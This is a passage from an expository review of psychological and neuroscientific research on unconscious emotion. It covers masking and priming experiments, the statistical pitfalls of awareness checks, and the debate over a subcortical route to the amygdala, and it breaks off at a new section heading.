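Many everyday examples of unconscious emotion concern a disposition, a standing tendency to feel or act in certain ways. A woman might be angry with her father for years without realising it. She is still angry with him while she is asleep, when presumably she feels no anger. An episode of anger, by contrast, starts at a particular time and may be over in a few minutes.

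All sides can agree that a disposition may go unnoticed, but some philosophers would not call it an emotion. Whiting draws an analogy with a bird's alarm call. We say that a sleeping bird *has* an alarm call, but the call itself is the sound it makes when in danger. Similarly, the woman has a tendency to feel angry, but her anger consists of the occasions when she feels it.

An example on the Clinical Philosophy blog (2015) is harder to classify. A patient doesn't know that she is angry but feels a vague inner tension. The blogger thinks we can call this unconscious anger if we like, because it can develop into ordinary anger, but warns against imagining that a complete anger is already there before she feels it. The patient does feel tension, so she is a poor example of an emotion with no feeling at all.

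The snake-fearful participants had a disposition too, because they feared snakes before they came to the laboratory. In the drink studies, by contrast, Winkielman and colleagues think that the hidden faces caused a temporary reaction, which in the single-sip study wore off while students filled in a questionnaire. A critic therefore can't dismiss the result by saying that everyone has unnoticed dispositions. Díaz objects more broadly that neither dispositions nor feelings that people fail to reflect on can adequately account for unconscious emotion.

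### How much of the dispute is about words?

Much of the disagreement is about how to define emotion. LeDoux and Brown present the claim that emotions can never be unconscious as an implication of their theory, but they had already defined fear as a conscious feeling, so no experiment could have found unconscious fear in their sense. A blogger at Conscious Entities (2017) rejects the higher-order theory of consciousness but says he can largely accept their account of how fear works, given that definition.

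Barrett, Niedenthal and Winkielman (2005), in their *Introduction* to a book on emotion and consciousness, compare researchers with different definitions to people living on different planets. They asked their contributors to define "emotion" and "consciousness".

Apart from how they use the word "emotion", Winkielman and Berridge hold a position close to LeDoux's. All three think that a hidden stimulus can change a person's body or behaviour without causing any feeling, and that partly separate systems produce the reaction and the awareness of it. When the stimulus is a threat, Winkielman and Berridge can call the result "unconscious affect" and LeDoux can call it a "defensive response" without disagreeing about what happened.

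Experiments have yet to settle whether unfelt reactions come in distinct kinds. LeDoux and Brown think that people learn to tell fright from panic or dread partly by acquiring schemas for them, and that every emotion requires awareness of the self. If so, unfelt reactions should differ only as much as the survival circuits do, and nothing unfelt should closely resemble guilt or pride. Winkielman and Berridge leave the question open. They note that the amygdala responds differently to visible expressions of fear and anger, and they ask whether hidden expressions of fear, anger, disgust and sadness produce different bodily reactions and behaviour without any feeling. The study in which hidden guilt words affected behaviour differently from other negative words may be evidence of distinct unfelt reactions, but the words may have activated only the concept of guilt.

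Felt and unfelt reactions may also have different effects. LeDoux and Brown think conscious emotions can help people make decisions and imagine how they will feel in future. If the feeling itself matters for this, an unfelt reaction should be less useful for planning than an equally strong felt one. Unfelt reactions also seem to affect considered judgements, such as how much students would pay for a drink. This doesn't contradict LeDoux and Brown, who also think that survival circuits can influence the cortex through arousal and attention. A better experiment would compare how felt and unfelt reactions with equally strong bodily responses affect choices about the following week.

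The strength of the reaction also matters for Whiting. He can plausibly say that students overlooked a slight feeling after eight hidden faces. It would be much harder to say this about people who had a strong reaction for a full minute, paid attention to how they felt, and still reported nothing. Winkielman and Berridge themselves list whether a strong reaction can be unconscious as an open question.

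If felt and unfelt reactions had the same causes, bodily changes and effects on behaviour, it would be sensible to call both affect. If the unfelt ones amounted to a little sweating and a shift of attention, "defensive response" would be a better name. Whiting would not call an unfelt reaction an emotion in either case, because he thinks an emotion consists entirely of feeling.

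## Were the stimuli really unseen?

The drink studies and the snake and spider experiment are evidence of unconscious emotion only if the masks really hid the pictures. If some participants glimpsed a face or a spider, their reactions may have been ordinary responses to something they saw. Critics think this happened often, and some conclude that people don't react emotionally to a picture unless they are at least dimly aware of it.

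### What a score near chance can show

In the first drink study, participants picked out the hidden face 51.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The t value, which is this difference divided by its standard error, was close to 1, so the standard error was about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 48% to 55%. The result is compatible with guessing, but also with an average accuracy of 55%.

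Accuracy of 55% could still mean that people saw some of the faces. A person who saw the face on one trial in ten and guessed on the rest would be right 55% of the time, because half of the guesses would be correct. The experimenters flashed eight faces before each drink, so someone with a one-in-ten chance of seeing each face would have a 57% chance of seeing at least one. There is no evidence that this happened, and 55% is the top of the interval, but the test can't rule it out.

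Many researchers try to exclude participants who saw the stimuli by testing everyone and analysing only those who score at or below chance. The psychologist David Shanks explained in 2017 that this misleads because every score is partly luck. Someone whose true accuracy is 60% will get 8 or fewer right out of 16 about 28% of the time. In an experiment on 100 such people, the researcher would wrongly label about 28 of them "unaware". If those 28 took the test again, they would average about 60%, an example of regression to the mean. Any effect of the pictures on this group would look unconscious.

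Longer tests help, but slowly. On a 100-trial test, someone whose true accuracy is 60% has less than a 3% chance of scoring 50 or below, but someone whose true accuracy is 55% has about an 18% chance. Measuring one person's accuracy to within two percentage points would take about 2,400 trials.

Some researchers exclude only the people who score significantly above chance, which is even more lenient. *Are visual threats prioritized without awareness?* (Hedger, Gray and colleagues, 2016) describes a much-cited experiment by Karin Mogg and others, in which anxious people seemed to attend to threatening words masked after 14 milliseconds. Mogg's team removed 5 of 32 participants for scoring above chance, but others could have seen a few words without scoring high enough to be excluded.

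Hedger and colleagues calculated how much awareness such checks could miss. In the masked-attention studies that included a check, it could reliably detect awareness only in participants whose true accuracy was about 68% or higher. Someone just below that level had at least a one-in-five chance of passing as unaware. On the simple assumption used above, a person with 68% accuracy sees the picture on more than a third of trials.

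These statistical problems are much more serious for studies that report an unconscious effect than for studies that find none, since a few people in the "unaware" group who can see the pictures may be enough to create the effect.

### Asking after every trial

A test at the end of an experiment can't show which pictures a person saw. In *Affective Processing Requires Awareness* (2015), Lähteenmäki, Hyönä and colleagues therefore asked some participants to rate visibility on the four-point Perceptual Awareness Scale after every trial. They ran five experiments with a total of 178 people.

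In the first experiment, participants were shown pictures of snakes, spiders, puppies, kittens, unpleasant food and desserts for 10, 40 or 80 milliseconds, each followed by a scrambled mask. In one block of trials they judged whether each picture was pleasant or unpleasant, and in another whether it showed an animal or an object. One trial in five had no picture.

At 10 milliseconds, people judged pleasantness correctly on about 53% of trials, reliably above chance. The ratings suggest that this was not unconscious affective processing, though anyone who assumed that so short a flash is invisible would have reported it as such.

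| What the person reported seeing | Pleasant or unpleasant: correct | Animal or object: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 50% |
| A glimpse | 63% | 67% |
| Something they thought they could identify | 91% | 94% |
| A clear picture | 96% | 97% |

When people reported seeing nothing, their answers were no better than guesses. They reported at least a glimpse on nearly half of the 10-millisecond trials, and those trials can account for the better-than-chance score overall. At 40 milliseconds, they reported seeing nothing on only 3% of trials. Masks and screens differ between experiments, so these figures don't transfer directly to the 30-millisecond flashes of the 1994 experiment. But the figures make it harder to assume that nobody saw anything in that experiment, even though Öhman and Soares ran a separate recognition test.

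People also took about 70 milliseconds longer to judge whether a picture was pleasant than to judge whether it showed an animal. This is evidence against Zajonc's idea that a good-or-bad reaction comes before recognition. It is weaker evidence against Öhman's view, because sweating and a racing heart could begin before a person is ready to press a button.

An unseen picture might influence people without helping them deliberately choose an answer, so the last two experiments tested priming. A hidden picture came just before a visible one, and participants classified the visible one as quickly as they could. People are usually faster when the two match, for instance when both are pleasant. Lähteenmäki and colleagues found this effect when the hidden picture was shown for 80 milliseconds but not for 10. They found no reliable priming on trials where people reported seeing nothing or only a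 glimpse.

However, the ratings are weak evidence. Only 16 people in each priming experiment gave them, and the design split these people into two groups of eight. With groups that small, only a very large effect would be detectable.

Lähteenmäki and colleagues also ran a meta-analysis of earlier masking studies. On average, these studies reported a large unconscious effect, with a correlation of about 0.55, but the effect was smaller in studies that checked awareness more carefully. We would expect this if glimpses of the stimuli produced some of the effect, though the trend was only just significant (p = 0.048).

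Lähteenmäki, Kauramäki and colleagues, in *Auditory Affective Processing Requires Awareness*, repeated the approach with sound. They hid laughs, cheers, and cries of fear or disgust in a babble of overlapping voices. When people reported hearing nothing, they could not tell pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones, and the sounds did not speed up their judgements of the faces that followed. Sound is a useful test because the brain needs less processing to extract emotion from it than from a picture, so unconscious affect should be easier to find. But the priming method was not very sensitive. In a version with 20 people that used voices for both the hidden first sound and the audible second one, there was no priming even when people heard the first sound.

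### Did the ratings destroy the effect?

Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer (2025), in *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness?*, argue that the 2015 priming experiments could hardly have found unconscious priming. The hidden pictures appeared for either 10 or 80 milliseconds, whereas the average in 88 earlier priming studies was 42. They think 10 milliseconds is probably too short for a picture to affect anyone, and 80 is long enough for most people to see it. When they reanalysed the 2015 data, they found no priming from the 10-millisecond pictures even on the few trials where people said they had seen them well, so the failure at 10 milliseconds is little evidence about the role of awareness.

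They also object that the same pictures served as both hidden primes and visible targets. Someone who has repeatedly pressed the "pleasant" key for a puppy may start to press it again when the puppy is hidden, without evaluating it. In an experiment they cite, people first classified the visible words "tulip" and "humor" as positive. The hidden word "tumor", made of parts of both, then had the effect of a positive word.

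Their third complaint is about the ratings. They calculate that people in the 2015 priming experiments reported at least a glimpse on 24% to 59% of the trials that had no hidden picture. A reported glimpse is therefore poor evidence that someone saw the picture, so Wentura and colleagues count a person as aware of its content only from the third point of the scale. This is reasonable, but in the first 2015 experiment, people who reported only a glimpse still judged pleasantness correctly 63% of the time. If a glimpse doesn't count as awareness of content, this result is evidence against the claim the experiment was supposed to support, that affective processing requires awareness.

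Their own experiments used angry and sad faces, with different photographs for the hidden faces (primes) and the visible ones (targets). Participants pressed one key for an angry target and another for a sad one. Only some also rated the visibility of the hidden face on every trial. The priming effect is how much longer participants took to respond when the hidden and visible expressions differed. The table gives this effect for faces hidden after 40 milliseconds.

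| Exposure of hidden faces | Visibility ratings? | People | Priming at 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied between 20, 40 and 60 ms | Yes | 116 | 15 ms |
| Varied between 20, 40 and 60 ms | No | 115 | −2 ms |
| Always 40 ms | No | 86 | 6 ms |
| Always 40 ms | Yes | 122 | −4 ms |

Of these results, the first and third support unconscious priming. In the first, an effect of 16 milliseconds remained on trials where people reported seeing nothing or a glimpse. In the third, people tested afterwards could barely tell hidden angry faces from hidden sad ones (d-prime was 0.06, equivalent to about 51% correct).

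The claim that ratings interfere rests on the fourth result. When people had to rate every hidden face, their average response time rose from about 650 to about 1,000 milliseconds, and priming vanished. It vanished even on trials where they said they had seen the face, so a lack of awareness can't be the reason. Wentura and colleagues suggest that people were trying to hold on to an impression of the hidden face to rate it later, which got in the way of the main task. If so, the lack of priming in 2015 might be a side effect of asking for ratings.

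But slow responses can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the first row were slow too and still showed priming. Wentura and colleagues propose that varying the exposure made it harder for participants to control how they divided their attention. In the second row, the average is about zero because the effect was positive in one experiment and negative in its near-repeat. They suggest that the repeat's instructions, which included a picture of the trial sequence, may have led people to ignore anything before the target. Each explanation is plausible, but they came up with them after seeing priming appear and disappear in a way nobody would have predicted.

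The hidden faces in the third row may not have been perfectly hidden either. The d-prime was only 0.06, but the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, was about 2 in favour of some ability to see the faces. Values between one third and 3 usually count as inconclusive. In interviews afterwards, about a quarter of participants said they could recognise the emotional expressions. This group showed no more priming than the others, but it included only 20 people.

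After this exchange, defenders of unconscious processing can say that a hidden expression sometimes influences people who can't identify it, and that the 2015 title overstates what the experiments established. Sceptics can say that no one has yet convincingly shown priming by a face that leaves no impression at all, since participants glimpsed the face on most of the "unaware" trials in the first row. They can add that the effect is small and fragile.

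Neither side has shown much about affective reactions. Wentura and colleagues note that the same method works with hidden arrows and numbers, which start people towards pressing one key or the other. A hidden angry face could likewise start people towards pressing the "anger" key without upsetting them. The method tests whether people can process emotional information unconsciously, not whether this processing causes an affective reaction.

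### Do unseen threats attract attention?

Attention is closer to what Öhman had in mind, since a system for detecting danger ought to draw people's attention to it. Hedger and colleagues combined studies that used three methods and tested 2,696 people in total.

The first was the masked visual probe. A threatening and a neutral picture flash side by side, masks replace them, and a dot or letter appears in one of the two places. If people respond faster when it appears where the threat was, the threat probably drew their attention. The studies showed a small effect overall. The effect was moderately large for fearful faces, at 0.58 standard deviations, but not reliable for angry faces, disgusted faces or threatening words. This is hard to reconcile with a general threat detector, because an angry face looking straight at someone is a more direct threat than a frightened one. Frightened faces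 also have wide eyes with a lot of visible white, which may make them easier to see regardless of the emotion they express.

This part of the analysis has little data on the snake and spider pictures Öhman used. The only relevant sample is ten people from Beaver, Mogg and Bradley's conditioning study.

The effect was larger when the mask appeared after 30 to 34 milliseconds than after 12 to 17. Hedger and colleagues cite research by Luiz Pessoa and others in which most people could reliably detect pictures masked after about 30 milliseconds, so partial awareness may explain the larger effect. But they admit that a longer exposure also gives the brain a stronger signal, whether or not the person sees anything. Every method of hiding a picture weakens this signal, so when an effect disappears, the cause may be the weaker signal rather than the lack of awareness.

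Two meta-analyses of masking offer some evidence that glimpses of the stimuli explain the effects, but each found different evidence. Lähteenmäki and colleagues found smaller effects in studies with better awareness checks, but no influence of exposure time. Hedger and colleagues found an influence of exposure time, but no difference between studies with and without an objective check. The two analyses covered different kinds of study, and nearly all the checks in the attention research were weak, so comparing them had little chance of revealing a difference. Still, if glimpses were the main cause, we would hope to see both patterns in both analyses.

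In the second method, binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different picture and the person sees the two alternately. Threatening pictures tended to appear first or stay visible longer, a medium-sized effect. But in many of these studies the person could see the threatening picture for part of each trial, so the advantage may have arisen while it was visible.

The third method is breaking continuous flash suppression. One eye sees a picture, the other sees rapidly changing patterns that hide it, and the researcher times how long the picture takes to break through into awareness. The results were highly inconsistent. Hedger and colleagues conclude that the behavioural evidence for unconscious threat detection is "very weak", but they did not examine sweating, Öhman's main measure.

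### Sweating and learned fear

In an experiment published in 2015, Nicholas Hedger, Wendy Adams and Matthew Garner hid threatening pictures behind flashing patterns and measured people's sweating through skin conductance. The pictures sometimes broke through into awareness anyway, and they increased sweating only when people saw them. This result challenges Öhman more directly than any priming study does, although flashing patterns may suppress a picture more thoroughly than his masks did.

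Van der Ploeg and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of bodily responses to hidden stimuli and reported that 41% of the comparisons between negative and control stimuli were significant. If hidden stimuli never had any effect, only about 5% should have been. Researchers are more likely to publish significant results, which would inflate the percentage, but probably not from 5 to 41. So the stimuli did affect people's bodies, but we can't tell from the percentage whether people had glimpsed them. A 16-millisecond flash that half the participants can partly see would produce significant results too.

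The evidence that people can learn to fear an unseen picture is worse. In 2020 Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard reviewed 41 studies of fear conditioning in people supposedly unaware of what predicted the shock, and found methodological problems in 39 of them. Some had poor masks or poor tests of awareness. Others had a problem with the order of trials. If shocks never come several times in a row, participants can expect one after a run of trials without one, and sweat more for that reason, even if they have learned nothing about the hidden picture. Better studies were less likely to report learning without awareness.

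A sceptic can also argue that the people who predicted shocks slightly better than chance in Öhman and Soares's lever experiment may have caught an occasional glimpse of the animal, rather than sensing their own bodily reactions. The group that had to name the animal did no better than chance, but a 200-step lever can register a faint suspicion that a two-way guess would miss.

### Exposure times set for each person

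A single exposure time may not hide a face from everyone. In *Remaking "The Unconscious" Paradigm, Act I*, Tsikandilakis, Bali and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the exposure time separately for each of 282 healthy volunteers and for each facial expression.

In a first session, volunteers saw masked faces and blurs for about 7, 14 or 21 milliseconds and said after each one whether they had seen a face. For each volunteer, the researchers then picked the exposure at which that person could not tell faces from blurs. They required a Bayes factor that favoured chance performance, not just a non-significant difference from chance. A week later, each volunteer saw frightened, angry, happy, sad and neutral faces at the exposure picked for them while the researchers recorded sweating, heart rate and facial expressions.

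The type of face made no difference. For skin conductance the Bayes factor was 0.03, so the data were about 33 times more probable if the hidden expressions had no effect than if they had one. For heart rate it was 0.14, so the data were about seven times more probable if there was no effect. The expressions did not change the volunteers' own faces or their ratings of how positive or negative the experience was.

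Tsikandilakis and colleagues also tried a common but worse method, which sets the exposure by hit rate alone. They chose the exposure at which a person said "yes" to half of the faces. But a cautious person might say "yes" to half the faces and only 5% of the blurs, which would give a d-prime of about 1.6 and mean that they could see the faces fairly well. With exposures chosen this way, bodily responses did differ between expressions, but only on trials where people said they had seen a face. The responses occurred even when people said this after being shown a blur.

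This result would neatly show how experimenters can mistake conscious reactions for unconscious ones, but the numbers are hard to believe. The increase in sweating was 6.89 standard deviations when people correctly reported a face and 4.46 when they imagined one. Psychologists usually call 0.8 standard deviations a large effect. The women's skin conductance averaged 0.037 microsiemens with a standard deviation of 0.001, although people normally differ a great deal in how much they sweat. Something may be wrong with the calculation or the reporting. The main result comes from the same laboratory, equipment and kind of analysis, so it deserves some caution too.

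Tsikandilakis and colleagues say they have "disproved" the idea that imperceptible stimuli can produce bodily responses. If the figures are sound, they have good evidence that briefly masked faces do not make healthy people sweat. This conclusion is narrower than their claim, and Öhman could accept most of it, since the key responses in 1994 came from people shown an animal they strongly feared. The 2026 experiment used no snakes or spiders, had no exposure longer than 21 milliseconds, and excluded anyone with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder, which would include a diagnosed phobia.

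The result is closer to the drink studies, which also showed happy and angry faces to ordinary volunteers for a very short time, though these volunteers weren't offered a drink. But skin conductance doesn't show whether a feeling is positive or negative, and in Winkielman and colleagues' view, people's ratings of their feelings need not change. The most relevant finding is that the volunteers' own expressions didn't change, since a positive reaction to a smile might show up as a slight smile. However, software that analyses video could miss a movement that small.

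Tsikandilakis and colleagues don't reject unconscious emotion altogether. In two further experiments, they showed faces for a full second and argued that people react emotionally before they are aware of what they have seen. As part of their evidence, they cite participants' reports that they felt a bodily response when the face first appeared and became aware of the face slightly later. People probably cannot judge the order of two such events by introspection. A better finding is that people told to suppress their reactions could keep their faces neutral but could not reduce their sweating or heart rate. This fits Öhman's claim that a fear response runs its course once it has started, although everyone in these experiments could see the pictures.

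Strict awareness tests have therefore most weakened claims about faces and ordinary volunteers. Lähteenmäki and colleagues accepted that a phobia might make people sensitive enough to react to a threat they can't see, and recommended testing people with phobias under equally strict conditions. The obvious experiment would use pictures of spiders and flowers to set the exposure separately for each spider-fearful person, then record sweating on trials without ratings. If they still sweated more at the spiders than at the flowers, the usual objections to the 1994 result would be much weaker. If they did so only when they had glimpsed the picture, Öhman would have to give up the claim that fear can start without any awareness, but could still say that it starts before people know what they are looking at.

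## How the brain responds to unseen threats

Since the late 1990s, those who argue that fear can be unconscious have relied on brain scans as well as measurements of sweating. In several experiments, the amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in each temporal lobe, responded to threatening faces that people said they had not seen. The usual explanation is that visual signals reach the amygdala by a short route that bypasses the parts of the brain needed for conscious sight.

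### A shortcut to the amygdala

Most visual signals travel from the eye to a relay in the thalamus and then to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. From there they pass through further visual areas, which work out what the object is, and the last of these send signals to the amygdala. The proposed shortcut has fewer steps:

1. The retina sends signals to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to steer the eyes.
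2. The colliculus sends them on to the pulvinar, a large nucleus at the back of the thalamus.
3. The pulvinar sends them to the amygdala, which can start a bodily response.

The idea of a fast visual route to the amygdala comes from research on hearing in rodents. McFadyen, Mattingley and Garrido (2019) explain in *An afferent white matter pathway from the pulvinar to the amygdala* that researchers found a route that quickly carries auditory signals of threat to the amygdala, even after the auditory cortex has been destroyed. Other researchers then looked for a visual equivalent in people. They expect it to carry only coarse information, roughly what remains of a face in a very blurred photograph.

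Such a route through the superior colliculus would fit Öhman's theory well, because the amygdala could receive a rough version of the picture before the mask interrupted processing in the cortex. But the theory could be right even without this shortcut, because the cortex also processes a good deal unconsciously and could pass an unseen picture on to the amygdala. The masked threat words that made people with spider phobia sweat must have involved the cortex, because reading depends on it.

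### The first scans

In *Masked Presentations of Emotional Facial Expressions Modulate Amygdala Activity without Explicit Knowledge*, Whalen and colleagues (1998) scanned ten healthy people with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. A fearful or happy face appeared for 33 milliseconds, followed by a neutral face for 167 milliseconds. Eight of the ten people said they had not seen any fearful or happy expressions. Their amygdalas still responded more to the hidden fearful faces than to the happy ones.

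Fearful and happy faces look different, though, so the amygdala might have responded to something as simple as wide eyes. The experimenters also did not test awareness while the faces appeared. J. S. Morris, Öhman and Raymond Dolan addressed both problems in another experiment that year.

Researchers showed ten men two angry faces and followed one of them with a 100-decibel burst of white noise. Half the men heard the noise after one face and half after the other, so a difference in the faces' appearance could not explain the results. The men then lay in a PET scanner, which measures blood flow, and heard no noise during the scans. On some trials an angry face appeared for 30 milliseconds before a neutral one replaced it and masked it. On others the neutral face came first, which left the angry face visible. The men pressed one button if they saw an angry face, even briefly, and another if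 they did not.

Participants reported every visible angry face and none of the masked ones. Even so, they sweated more at the masked angry face that had been paired with a noise than at the other masked angry face, and their right amygdala was more active. When the faces were visible, the left amygdala was instead more active in response to the face paired with the noise.

A detection rate of zero doesn't prove that the men were unaware of the faces. They saw some angry faces plainly, and may have answered "no" when they glimpsed another but weren't sure. Making them guess which of the two angry faces had appeared would have been a stricter test.

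In *A subcortical pathway to the right amygdala mediating "unseen" fear*, Morris, Öhman and Dolan (1999) looked for the route the signal takes to the amygdala. According to *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a review of brain asymmetries, they found that masking strengthened the correlation between activity in the right amygdala and activity in the pulvinar and superior colliculus. The left amygdala showed no such change. This result is consistent with a subcortical route, but activity in the three regions could be correlated without one driving the next, and the signal might also have passed through the cortex.

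Later scans have mostly produced similar results. *Subliminal Emotional Faces Elicit Predominantly Right-Lateralized Amygdala Activation* (2022) is a meta-analysis of functional MRI studies. In one of them, by Belinda Liddell and others, fearful faces masked after about 17 milliseconds activated the colliculus, the pulvinar and both amygdalas. In another, by Swann Pichon and others, hidden faces activated several areas of the cortex but not the amygdala.

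Öhman's group returned to phobias in *Fear and the Amygdala* (Carlsson, Petersson and colleagues, 2004), which used PET to scan people with phobias while showing them pictures of the animal they feared, pictures of an animal that other people often fear (such as a spider for someone with a snake phobia) and neutral pictures. When the pictures were masked too quickly for awareness, the amygdala responded to both kinds of animal. When people had time to see the pictures, the feared animal activated the amygdala and a wider network involved in emotion, while the other animal produced no detectable response.

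Carlsson and colleagues' results fit the idea of a crude early alarm that the cortex later corrects. They also suggest that an active amygdala is not enough for fear. In the 1994 experiment, sweating at masked pictures depended on which animal each person feared, but the amygdala response in Carlsson's study did not. The two studies tested different people in different laboratories, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat amygdala activation as a measurement of fear.

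### Faces in a blind field

Damage to the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain leaves a person blind in the opposite half of their visual field. Some of these patients can nevertheless guess what is in the blind half far more accurately than chance, an ability called blindsight. *A little history goes a long way* (2020) describes how Lawrence Weiskrantz, who did much of the early research, had patients press a second key after each guess to report whether they had seen anything. In affective blindsight, patients respond to emotional expressions on faces they say they cannot see. These patients matter to the debate because the damage has removed the first cortical stage of the main visual route.

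The best-known patient is G.Y., who lost most of his left primary visual cortex in a car accident when he was eight. Morris, DeGelder and colleagues scanned him at 44 for *Differential extrageniculostriate and amygdala responses to presentation of emotional faces* (2001). He looked at a central cross while fearful and happy faces appeared for one second on either side. He had to say whether each face was male or female. Fearful faces on his blind side activated both amygdalas more than happy ones did.

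In a second experiment, researchers showed him the faces of an angry woman and an angry man. A loud noise followed the woman's face whenever it appeared on his seeing side, but never when it appeared on his blind side. When the faces appeared on his blind side, both amygdalas and the superior colliculus responded more to the woman's face than to the man's. Faces on that side did not increase activity in visual and frontal cortex as visible faces did.

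Sceptics such as Ian Phillips can reply that blindsight is very poor conscious vision, which patients are reluctant to call seeing. G.Y.'s results give this view some support. He denied seeing any faces, but in the first experiment he reported that "something happened" when one appeared on his blind side, which resembles the weak glimpse on the Perceptual Awareness Scale. He also judged the sex of those faces correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% on his seeing side.

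However, he had long distinguished this awareness from ordinary seeing, and it occurred less often in the second experiment, where his amygdala still responded. In that experiment, he called the unseen woman a man about two-thirds of the time. If he had seen her dimly, he should have been right at least about half the time, but there were too few trials to conclude much from this.

Patients who do no better than chance when guessing what is in their blind field are better evidence against the sceptics. *Right Hemisphere Dominance for Unconscious Emotionally Salient Stimuli* (2021) reviews studies in which such patients still respond faster to what they can see when a fearful face appears in the blind field. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* (2018) reports that damage to the pulvinar disrupts this effect, as expected if the effect depends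 on the shortcut. It also describes an experiment in which healthy people showed a similar effect with masked fearful faces while a weak electric current inhibited their visual cortex.

Brain damage can change the connections that remain, so these patients may not tell us much about everyone else. In *Subcortical Connections to Human Amygdala and Changes following Destruction*, Tamietto and colleagues (2012) found extensive changes in the connections between these deep structures after damage to the visual cortex. G.Y.'s brain had 36 years to adapt to his injury and may have built up a route that contributes little in people with normal sight.

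We also don't know what he felt. Morris and colleagues tried to record his sweating, but the signal was too noisy to use, and they report no ratings of his mood. His amygdala responses are evidence that an unseen face can affect a part of the brain involved in emotion, but they aren't evidence that he had an emotion he didn't feel.

### The case for the cortex

Pessoa and Adolphs (2010), in *Emotion processing and the amygdala*, argue that the shortcut probably plays little part in human vision. They think the cortex is fast enough without it, and cite how long cells in the monkey brain take to respond to visual stimuli.

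| Part of the monkey brain | Time to respond (ms) |
|---|---|
| Superior colliculus | 40–70 |
| Pulvinar | 60–80 |
| Frontal eye fields (cortex) | As early as 40–70 |
| Inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects | As early as 60–85 |
| Amygdala | 100–200 |

The amygdala is the slowest structure in the table to respond, so there is no sign that it responds before the cortex. In monkeys, its responses to threatening faces differ from its responses to neutral or friendly ones only after 120 to 250 milliseconds. Pessoa and Adolphs also cite recordings from people in which single cells in the amygdala first responded at about 200 milliseconds.

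Their anatomical objection is that the second and third steps of the shortcut don't connect. The visual layers of the colliculus connect to the lower part of the pulvinar, but the fibres to the amygdala start from a different part, nearer the midline, and the pulvinar seems to lack long internal connections between the two parts. Destroying the colliculus has little effect on pulvinar cells, whereas destroying the primary visual cortex silences those in the lower part. The comparison with rats is also doubtful, because sound goes through several stages of analysis before it reaches the auditory cortex.

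Pessoa and Adolphs suggest that visual signals instead spread through many routes at once, including some that skip stages of the cortex. One runs from the thalamus directly to visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex. In monkeys without that cortex, signals on this route still activate many of those areas. The route could also explain some of G.Y.'s abilities, including judging whether a face was male or female, which seems rather demanding for a crude alarm system.

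Some researchers dispute that the amygdala responds regardless of attention and awareness. When people have to concentrate on a difficult task, the brain's response to emotional pictures shrinks greatly or disappears. Activity in the pulvinar seems to depend on what people think they see. In one scanning study, it responded when participants wrongly reported a change in a picture, but not when they missed a real one.

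Unconscious detection of fearful faces may not require an amygdala. Disease destroyed both amygdalas of a patient known as S.M., yet when flashing patterns hid faces from her, she became aware of fearful ones sooner than happy ones, as healthy people did. However, the wide eyes of fearful faces may be enough to explain the difference.

Pessoa and Adolphs accept that people sometimes process emotional information without awareness, so their criticism of the shortcut does not rule out emotions being triggered unconsciously. Pessoa has separately criticised the early masking scans for poor checks on awareness. Brian Cornwell and others gave that criticism some support when they found that people who were better at detecting masked conditioned pictures also had larger conditioned responses to them. *On the unconscious subcortical origin of human fear* (2007) defends the shortcut, but says that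 most of the evidence concerns pictures people could have noticed but did not attend to.

### Electrodes inside the amygdala

Scanners are too slow to measure timing differences of milliseconds. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and these can record the amygdala directly. In *A fast pathway for fear in human amygdala*, Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues (2016) found that the amygdala responded to visible fearful faces, but not to happy or neutral ones, starting 74 milliseconds after the faces appeared, well before the visual cortex responded to fear. Only the coarse information in the faces produced this early response, as expected if the signal took the shortcut.

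Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested responses to hidden faces in *Rapid Processing of Invisible Fearful Faces in the Human Amygdala*. They filtered photographs to leave either the coarse patches of light and dark or the fine detail, showed each one for 33 milliseconds, and then covered it with visual noise. Patients guessed whether each face was fearful, happy or neutral, and were right for about 29% of the coarse faces, where chance was 33%.

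In the nine patients with usable recordings, the amygdala responded more to coarse images of fearful faces than to coarse images of neutral ones, starting 88 milliseconds after the face appeared. Happy faces and fine detail had no such effect. Electrodes in the visual cortex detected no difference that early, and the first difference in the early visual areas appeared at 344 milliseconds.

These recordings weaken the objection that the amygdala is too slow. But Wang and colleagues had usable electrodes from only four to six patients in each cortical region they examined, and none of those regions was in the upper visual pathway, which can also process hidden pictures. A fast signal could therefore have travelled through parts of the cortex that they did not record. Some tests also treated the 33 recording points in the amygdala as independent, although they came from nine people.

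Wang and colleagues also report a rhythmic response from 45 milliseconds. That is surprisingly early, since Pessoa and Adolphs put the fastest known responses in the human visual cortex at just under 60 milliseconds. One cycle of the rhythm lasts about 33 milliseconds, so this kind of analysis can't time the start of the response very precisely, and the 88-millisecond result is more believable.

About half the patients could identify the expressions on unfiltered faces better than chance, so the researchers left those faces out of the analysis. The first brain-scan studies showed unfiltered faces for about the same length of time. They used neutral faces as masks, which may have hidden the expressions better than visual noise does, but the patients' results are still a reason to doubt that everyone in those studies saw nothing.

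Not every recording shows a fast response. *Neural processing of visual information under interocular suppression* (2014) describes a patient whose amygdala responded to fearful faces hidden by flashing patterns only after about 140 milliseconds, and to fine detail as well as coarse. This doesn't fit a fast shortcut that carries only coarse detail, but the evidence comes from one patient, and the faces were hidden by a different method.

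The anatomical objection has also weakened. *Rapid processing of threatening faces in the amygdala of nonhuman primates* reports that tracing nerve fibres in monkeys revealed a path from the colliculus through the pulvinar to the amygdala. It adds that the visual cortex might still influence the fast response through its connections to the colliculus and pulvinar.

A shortcut to the amygdala probably exists in primates, but it may not be a threat detector. McFadyen and colleagues (2017), in *A Rapid Subcortical Amygdala Route for Faces*, measured the magnetic fields of people's brains and found evidence of a fast route that carried information about faces, whether they were fearful or neutral, coarse or detailed. In the 2016 recordings, photographs of emotionally arousing scenes did not produce the fast response, which would be odd if the route detected danger in general. Cells in the monkey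 pulvinar respond even faster to snakes than to threatening faces, which fits Öhman's theory, but those snakes were visible. Neither set of amygdala recordings from patients used images of the animals that his theory is mainly about.

### Learned threat in the visual cortex

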